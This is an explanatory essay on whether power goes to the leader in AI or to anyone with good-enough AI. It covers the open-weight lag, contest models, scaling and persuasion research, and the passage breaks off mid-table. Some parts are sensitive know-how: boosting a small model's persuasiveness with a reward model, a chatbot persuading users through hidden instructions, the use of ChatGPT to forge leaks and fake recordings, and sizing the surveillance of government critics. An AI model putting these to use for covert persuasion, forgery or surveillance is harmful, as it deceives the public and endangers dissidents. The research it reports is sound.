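# Whether Power Depends on Leading in AI or on Widely Available AI

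## What the dispute is about and how large the lead is

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about which companies, governments and individuals it will make more powerful. Some expect power to go to whoever has the best AI, while others expect it to go to everyone whose AI is good enough. The answer affects whether export controls on chips achieve anything lasting, whether developers should publish their models, and whether a country gains more from pursuing the most capable system or from using ordinary ones.

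Power here means the ability to get one's way against opposition or without others' consent, so a firm can benefit from AI without gaining power. A firm that uses AI to draft its contracts faster has become more productive, but it has gained power only if it can now win a lawsuit it would have lost, or drop a supplier that used to set the terms.

The dispute is over whether power depends on an actor's lead, which is how far its AI is ahead of another's, or on its level, which is what its AI can do regardless of what anyone else's can do. If power depends on the lead, an actor gains nothing from better AI when its rivals' AI improves just as much. If power depends on the level, an actor gains when its AI reaches the threshold for a task, the point at which it does the job and further improvement adds little. Suppose every model in the world improved overnight by a year's worth of progress.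 Someone who holds the first view should expect no shift in power, while someone who holds the second should expect a shift toward actors whose AI had fallen just short of some threshold and now clears it.

The boldest argument for leading is that the first actor to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, gains a "decisive strategic advantage" that may never end. Asia Society disputes this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that AI development has no finish line, that competitors will replicate what works, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes another route to dominance, deploying AI on a huge scale, which does not require the best models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that AI's influence on geopolitics depends on the technology's trajectory,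 part of which can be measured.

### Models, compute and access

An AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model predicts the text better. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that training the American model Grok 4 took nearly a hundred times as many.

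Running a trained model, called inference, uses compute each time. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about a word or less, and sellers charge by the million. In the spring of 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens that its V4 Pro model read and $3.48 per million that it wrote.

With a closed model, the user sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back, but cannot see the procedure in between. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights and enough code for anyone to run them. An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. Someone who downloads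 such a model can run and alter it but could not rebuild it from scratch.

Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not. Those known to the public are mostly closed, so the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models is the usual measure of how far widely available AI trails the frontier.

### Three units for one gap

The lead is most commonly measured in months, as the time the follower takes to reach a level that the leader has already reached. It can also be measured in points on a test, or by the tasks that one model can do and the other cannot. In September 2026, Mozilla gave the closed models' lead in all three forms: about 4.4 months, five points on an index of general ability, and the ability to complete tasks 1.74 times as long.

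METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from early 2026, it was about twelve hours. Mozilla concluded that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours, and that neither can do tasks over twelve. If so, the lead matters only for tasks between eight and twelve hours long, and people whose work lies outside that range have no reason to pay for it. The real limits are less sharp, since a model still fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

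A follower's lag in time and its gap in score can move in opposite directions. If a follower is four months behind a leader who gains two points a month, the gap is eight points. If progress speeds up to three points a month and the follower cuts its lag to three months, the gap grows to nine points.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a company that multiplies its training budget by about 3.6 every year with a developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. A model's error in predicting text falls with compute C roughly as A·C^(−0.155), down to a floor that no model can go below, so each further multiplication of compute reduces error by less than the last. With their figures, the gap in error widens for a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero. They conclude that power would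 probably disperse to individuals, though they doubt that their analysis holds in adversarial settings, where a small edge may decide who wins. Their evidence from real models was mixed, since the gap to the best model had closed quickly among models of similar price but had stayed constant or grown among models of similar size.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson later helped correct their own argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap closes in the long run on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the log log of compute, which is itself very slow. Task length has no ceiling in theory and has so far grown much faster than that.

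Yet the two kinds of measure can describe the same models. If a task consists of many independent steps and a model fails each with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose the follower fails 1% of steps and the leader 0.5%. Their accuracy differs by half a percentage point, and they manage about 69 and 139 steps. If some years later the follower fails 0.1% and the leader 0.02%, their accuracy differs by only 0.08 percentage points, but the leader manages about 3,500 steps to the follower's 700, so its advantage in task length has grown from twofold to fivefold. The lead has then shrunk for users who want fewer mistakes in short jobs and grown for those who want longer jobs done without help.

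The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the size of the lead depended on the test. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. It would therefore solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

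Whether American or Chinese models lead can depend on the task. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see, according to Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

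### The lead in December 2026

The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

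Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93, although the model did not change, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes better weights. As yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, such a figure measures the gap at the follower's level, and the current best model is further ahead. A lag of 93 days therefore does not mean that open models will reach 368 in 93 days.

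Averages over many days smooth out these jumps. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months, or about 7 points. The method favors open models, because it counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be strictly higher, the 2026 lag rose to six months.

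That slight widening and the finding that open models now catch up faster can both be true. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and reports that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. A closed laboratory opens an era with a new method and jumps ahead, then the gap closes as others work out the method, until the next jump. The time to match each era's first closed model can therefore fall while the average gap between open models and the best closed models holds steady or grows, particularly if the jumps come more often.

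This pattern is a poor basis for straight-line forecasts. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* projected that the shrinking lag on one popular index would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a related index.

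The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag in hacking and defense. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Most of the general estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months. That gap is small given that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese open-weight rivals combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

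### What the published figures leave out

The true lead may be larger, for two reasons. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. V4 Pro also looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance and that included private tests.

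The other reason is that outsiders cannot test models that a company has not released. Leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for reasons of safety, profit or competition. Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians as "unreleased", with no score. Raschka likewise warns that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier in private. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had been running Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, then Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind what Anthropic's customers could use and five months behind what Anthropic had. The published lag covers only released models, but the lag behind a company's internal models may matter more in a dispute about power.

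### Renting and owning

Customers of a closed model rent it. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a customer, limit what the model will do, monitor its use, or withdraw it. Fogelson and colleagues expect that where unbounded performance is valuable, those who can sustain the spending may dictate terms, and may restrict both harmful uses and uses that are only bad for their own business.

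Some of these limits already apply. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the closed American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So for a user whose purpose the developer forbids, the best model available may well be a weaker one with open weights.

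A copy of a model is also hard to take back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the release of weights as irreversible. Websites can delete a model, which stops casual users, but copies remain. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make anyone install a repaired version, whereas the host of a closed model can update it for every user at once.

Under the definition of power used here, whether a government rents a model or runs its own copy matters as much as a few months of lag. Renting a frontier model may give a government great power over its rivals but none over the company that runs the model, because the government needs that company's consent every day. It can run an open-weight model without such consent, but only if it has its own machines.

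Owners get this independence by accepting less capable models. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) says that locally run models keep data away from any company, but rates them "qualitatively less useful" for general work in theoretical physics and warns that institutions which allow nothing else will put their theorists at a disadvantage. Many users' tasks are well within these models' abilities. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a challenge, and only 17% said that the models did not perform well enough. One participant in *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum discussion, has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but still sometimes chooses a small open-weight model for programming, because its mistakes force them to keep understanding the code.

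## How the rules of a contest decide what a lead is worth

Someone whose AI is three months behind the best may do just as well as the leader or get nothing, depending on how the activity rewards ability. The reward can be proportional to one's own ability. An apple picker who earns two dollars a box doubles her pay by picking twice as many, however fast the other pickers are. The reward can also depend only on passing a threshold, as in a driving test, which gives the same licence to someone who barely passes as to a racing driver. It can depend on rank, as in an election for mayor, where a thousand extra votes don't help a candidate whose rival also gains a thousand. Or it can stop growing at some limit. A restaurant with forty seats earns more as its cook gets faster, but only until every seat is full.

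A picker whose pay is proportional to output loses nothing when someone else is faster. If the contest has a threshold, a lead is decisive while only the leader has passed it, but has no value once both sides have. If there is a ceiling, a lead gradually loses value as the follower approaches it. A leader can keep its advantage however good both sides become only if the contest is decided by rank.

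The same ability can be valuable in more than one of these ways. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so a player who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program. But someone who enters a program in a tournament against other programs wants the strongest one. Likewise, a law firm's AI only has to be good enough when it drafts a lease, but in court it may have to be better than the other side's.

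### How much a contest leaves to luck

Even where rank decides, the better side sometimes loses. Economists often describe such contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying. If one side puts in x and the other puts in y, the first side's chance of winning is

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The inputs can be money, soldiers or compute. The exponent r sets how strongly the outcome depends on them. Hirshleifer (1989) calls it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. A side that puts in 10% more than its rival wins about 52% of the time if r is 1, 62% if r is 5, and 87% if r is 20.

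| r | 10% more than the rival | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain the exponent r as a measure of how little noise a contest has. As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort always wins, as in Lanchester's equations of combat. So r rises with anything that reduces luck, such as more accurate judging or more rounds. At r = 1, a side with a 10% advantage wins 52% of single games but about 68% of 101-game matches, the same chance it would have in a single game with r at about 8.

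When r = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total input. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" because the larger side's chance of winning exceeds its share, and contests with r below 1 "poor-rewarding" because the smaller side's chance exceeds its share.

Researchers have measured the exponent for AI in board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play Hex. A version with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to r = 1. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning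 Model*, found that playing strength also follows a power law in compute in Connect Four and Pentago. If other contests between AIs resemble Hex, an AI with 10% more compute than its opponent would win only slightly more than half the time, while one with ten times as much would win about nine times in ten. Jones warns, though, that the result could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

The exponent also depends on the unit in which a lead is measured. If ability grows as the square root of compute, then a contest with r = 1 in compute has r = 2 in ability, and a 10% lead in ability is worth more than a 10% lead in compute.

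Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the inputs, so if both sides' compute grows tenfold, the odds stay the same. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which they depend on the difference:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

With k at 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer used, a side with 110 units against 100 wins 60% of the time. If both sides grow tenfold, to 1,100 against 1,000, it wins 98% of the time. Under this formula, which depends on the difference between the sides, general progress makes the same percentage lead far more valuable. The Hex result instead fits the formula based on their ratio. Hirshleifer thought that ratios suit a clash on an open battlefield with full information, and that differences suit struggles in which the weaker side has refuges and the victor gets tired or distracted.

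A leader's chance of winning also falls as the number of rivals grows. With more than two sides, each side's chance is its x^r divided by the sum of everyone's. At r = 20, a leader that is 10% ahead of each of nine equal rivals wins 43% of the time and each rival wins about 6%, so the leader is by far the most likely winner but loses more often than it wins.

The formula counts only what a side commits to the contest, which may be much less than it owns. A company with ten times its rival's compute has no advantage if it commits a tenth of that compute and its rival commits everything. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argues that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. The richer side pulls further ahead only if the conflict is decisive enough.

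### What falling costs do for leaders and followers

Tullock's formula takes each side's input as given. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study how the distribution of AI ability changes as training gets cheaper. Better chips let a dollar buy more operations each year, and better algorithms produce more ability per operation. The cost of training a program to sort a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

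This has two effects. More actors can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and every budget, including the largest, buys a more capable model than before (the performance effect).

Suppose a new ability would cost $1 billion to train today and that costs fall tenfold every year. A large developer spends $100 million on a model, a smaller company $1 million and a hobbyist $1,000. The developer gets the ability after one year, the company after three and the hobbyist after six. By the time the hobbyist has it, the developer's $100 million buys training that would have cost $100 trillion at the start. The hobbyist is still five years behind, so the developer has kept its lead even though the old ability has spread.

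Large developers reach new abilities first because they start closest to every threshold and falling costs move everyone toward it at the same rate. Between the first and third years in the example, the developer is the only one with the ability. Pilz and colleagues expect such a leader to face weak competition or even hold a monopoly until others catch up.

A ceiling changes this by weakening the performance effect while leaving the access effect intact. By the early 2000s, programs could recognize handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so a leader had little left to gain, while followers could still catch up. The ceiling may also come from the use rather than the technology. If a voice-controlled device has to recognize only a fixed set of commands, better recognition of rare words doesn't help its owner. Persuasion may also have a ceiling.

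Leaders can still dominate after losing their technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers who rely on those products may stay even if a competitor's model is as good or better, because switching is hard.

Pilz and colleagues expect that in zero-sum contests, where one side gains only by beating another, even a marginal advantage may let leaders continue to dominate. Their examples are algorithmic trading, lawsuits and the competition for audiences' attention. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that even if all models converge in the long run, the one with more compute is slightly ahead at any given moment, so it may always win a prize for the best model.

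In Tullock's formula, the value of a lead depends on r, which is higher when luck matters less. A side with a 10% advantage wins 90% of contests if r is about 23. With a 1% advantage, r must be about 220. Trading may come close to that, since a slightly faster trader can win the same race thousands of times a day. A lawsuit happens once, before a judge or jury who may be hard to predict, so a marginally better AI should change few verdicts. Even under zero-sum rules, a shrinking lead keeps its value only if small advantages reliably affect who wins.

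### Which assumptions still hold

Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They acknowledge that reality departs from all three assumptions. The first two departures favor leaders, and the third favors followers.

Training budgets have grown very unequally. In the longer, 2023 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A hobbyist with a constant budget falls further behind a developer whose spending grows that fast, even though the hobbyist's models keep improving.

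AI developers share only some of their efficiency gains. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's, and some large developers design their own chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much such private advantages matter, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with its training compute, release date and developer. Methods that spread across the whole field made compute about 7.5 times as effective over the period, while some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

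Yet private methods did little to put the best models ahead. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of those models' performance to the compute used to build them. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. Private methods seem to have helped companies build good models with little compute more than they helped anyone build the best one, so unequal budgets are the more serious problem for the assumptions. The evidence is incomplete, because the compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' estimates and the study leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering.

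The assumption that people use only the models they train is the most clearly false. Anyone can rent a frontier model or download an open-weight one, so a hobbyist with no training budget can have a model that is months behind the frontier rather than five years behind. Pilz and colleagues also mention theft as a way to get a model. But a hobbyist who downloads a model depends on someone else's decision to publish it, while the access effect would eventually bring the same ability within reach even if nobody published anything.

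A rough calculation suggests that falling costs alone cannot explain why open-weight developers are so close behind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a training dollar becomes about 3.9 times as effective each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget should be about 20 months behind. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals combined, yet most general estimates of the open-weight lag are between three and eight months. Total spending is an imperfect guide to training budgets, but the discrepancy is large. Followers must be more efficient than leaders, or must be learning from them in ways this calculation leaves out.

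### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in ability

Gundlach and colleagues' "Meek Models" compares a leader whose budget grows every year with a follower whose budget stays at $1,000. Better chips multiply everyone's effective compute by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader's grows 14-fold because its budget also grows. The paper argues that the gap in loss, or error in predicting text, still eventually closes.

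Because returns diminish, increasing compute 14-fold each year removes only about a third of the leader's avoidable loss (the part above the floor) annually, while the follower removes about a fifth of its own. The leader pulls away at first, when both have a lot of loss left to remove, but the follower catches up once the leader has almost none left. If an older estimate of the returns to compute is right, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

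Whether this amounts to convergence in anything useful depends on how loss translates into ability. Fogelson and colleagues use a simplified link, in which a model gets an answer of T tokens entirely right with probability e^(−LT), where L is its avoidable loss per token. Applying this to the Meek Models figures, for an answer of 200 tokens, gives the following:

| Year | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap | Follower's success | Leader's success |
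|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 0% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 9% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.0015 | 0.000004 | 0.0015 | 74% | over 99.9% |

When the gap in loss is widest, neither model can do the task, so the lead gives no advantage. By year 20 the gap has shrunk by 94%, but the leader nearly always succeeds and the follower nearly always fails. By year 30 the follower is catching up on this task, but on one ten times as long it would succeed only 5% of the time, compared with 99% for the leader. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found a milder version of this effect, in which the large developer's advantage lasted longer when a task required several correct test answers instead of one.

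These figures are not forecasts, because the link is crude (a real answer can be right in many different wordings) and the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on a single model by year 20. But these limitations don't support the argument for convergence. If the leader's budget stops growing in year 13, at about $15 billion, its success rate in year 20 is still 83%, compared with the follower's 9%.

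The Meek Models argument is stronger for people who cannot easily see the difference between models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, this takes about 13 tokens when the gap in loss is widest and about 220 in year 20. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, concludes that users will find it increasingly hard to tell the models apart. That is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot a few short questions, but a company that has a model write millions of lines of code will see many more of its errors.

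Convergence should also come much sooner for people who run models but do not train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of the model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year. A model ten times as large corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute, so the training compute behind the models these users can afford rises much faster than the frontier does, until they can afford the frontier model itself. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this is why the gap had closed quickly among models of similar price. Small users gain the frontier's abilities this way only if frontier developers are willing to sell or publish their models.

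## Where good enough AI suffices for influence

An AI is good enough for a task when it can already overcome the resistance it meets and that resistance changes slowly or not at all. A forged letter, for example, only has to fool the clerk who reads it. If she still checks letters the way she did ten years ago, a forger whose AI already fools her gains nothing from a better one.

Good enough AI suffices for a task when improvements in an opponent's AI don't make the task harder. If a clerk checks letters by eye, a forger can keep using an old model, however much AI improves elsewhere. If the clerk's office buys a program that detects forgeries and updates it every month, the forger has to keep up, and the task becomes a contest. Persuasion may or may not be a contest. A voter doesn't grow more doubtful about a new tax because somebody has built a better chatbot, but a candidate's chances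 do fall when the rival campaign becomes more persuasive.

People can also become more resistant to persuasion without any progress in AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. When participants first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, its persuasive effect fell by 28%.

### What a better model adds to persuasion

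*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether persuasion requires the best model. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults exchanged messages with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points.

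Each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The instructions also mattered more than a tenfold increase in compute. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, which anyone can do, gained 2.3 points over telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

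The researchers also tried to make weak models more persuasive. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions, which took roughly fifty times as much compute to train.

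But someone with only a laptop could not have done this. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. Open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-4o, so a persuader could now build a reward model without OpenAI's consent, but would still need thousands of conversations with a record of how much each one changed someone's mind. The UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the research, withholds most transcripts from a later set of experiments, partly because they could help others train persuasive models.

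### Better than the best human persuaders

For many influence campaigns, AI is good enough once it matches the people they would otherwise employ. By one measure, an open-weight model from 2024 was already close to that level. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against experienced human debaters.

Frontier models have since gone well past it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several of them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers'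 firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Smaller models can also produce many claims quickly, so they may share much of this advantage, although the experiment did not include any. Accuracy seems to matter less, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

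The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to listen

These experiments paid people to discuss a chosen subject, which persuaders can rarely do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let users decide what to talk about. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and divided them into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation with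 a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

A single open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Basic income never came up for 40% of the hidden persuader's users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But this explains only part of why it had less effect than the open conversation. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If the whole effect came from the 60% of users who encountered the topic, it was about 0.057 among them, which is still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden persuader also had to fit its argument into a conversation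 about something else, while the open conversation was entirely about basic income.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measured only acceptance. In a real campaign, getting voters to receive the message may be harder.

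### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

Two covert campaigns show how much influence depends on distribution and credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reports that the company banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that wrote about the war between the United States and Iran.

The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local staff, who wrote much of what the center published and apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that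 the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation's impact 5 out of 6, on a scale where few campaigns score above 2.

In the Iranian operation, which OpenAI rated 4, the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. As far as anyone knows, the model was no better at articles than at comments, but established outlets gave the articles an audience and some credibility. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*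 (2026) reports that, across the operations, stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, was elaborate but less successful. It centered on a fake research institute that claimed real scholars among its experts. At least three of them, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, had never heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. OpenAI concluded that the campaign reached relatively small audiences. Since all three campaigns used ChatGPT, access to a better model is unlikely to explain why their results differed so much.

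A far more capable AI might still solve the problem of distribution, for instance by building relationships with thousands of editors at once. Fact-checks and official denials show only that a claim spread, and DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether such campaigns change public opinion remains uncertain.

### Whether the better persuader still wins

Campaigns compete for the limited time voters spend on politics, so the one with the best chatbot might win even if every campaign has an adequate one. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2026 that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals with a stronger case. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven frontier models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.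 Before the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns experimented with AI that texts with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

The argument for good enough AI is that better models bring diminishing returns, so a campaign can make up for a weaker model by reaching more people. Suppose two campaigns each get 100,000 voters into a conversation, and one uses a model trained with ten times as much compute as the other's. By the 2025 estimates, the better model moves each voter by about 11 points and the weaker one by about 9.4. The campaign with the weaker model can match its rival's total effect by talking to 17,000 more voters. If the rival's model were trained with a hundred times as much compute, the campaign would need to talk to 34,000 more.

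This reply has limits. In a very close election, 17,000 conversations may decide the result, and both campaigns may already be talking to everyone who will listen. A secret post-training method could also be worth more than extra compute, as the two versions of GPT-4o suggest. The estimates come from models available by May 2025, so they may not hold for much more capable ones.

When only one person has to be convinced, as when two companies lobby the same minister, reaching more people cannot make up for a weaker argument. A lead in persuasion therefore probably matters most when the audience is a judge, a minister or a board of directors, and least in a mass campaign, where the number of people reached varies far more than the effect on each.

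So far, mass persuasion by AI has had little visible effect. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no signs of it, and argues that there should be some by now if the results of persuasion experiments carried over to the real world, since every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology.

### Surveillance and fraud

Good enough AI often suffices more clearly for surveillance than for persuasion, because most people under surveillance aren't using AI to resist it. To find its critics, a government needs software that recognizes critical messages accurately enough for its staff to check the results.

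Suppose a ministry collects 10 million messages a day, 1,000 of which criticize the government, and has 50 employees who can each check 400. Its software finds 90% of the critical messages but also flags some harmless ones by mistake:

| Harmless messages flagged | Messages to check per day | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,900 | 253 |
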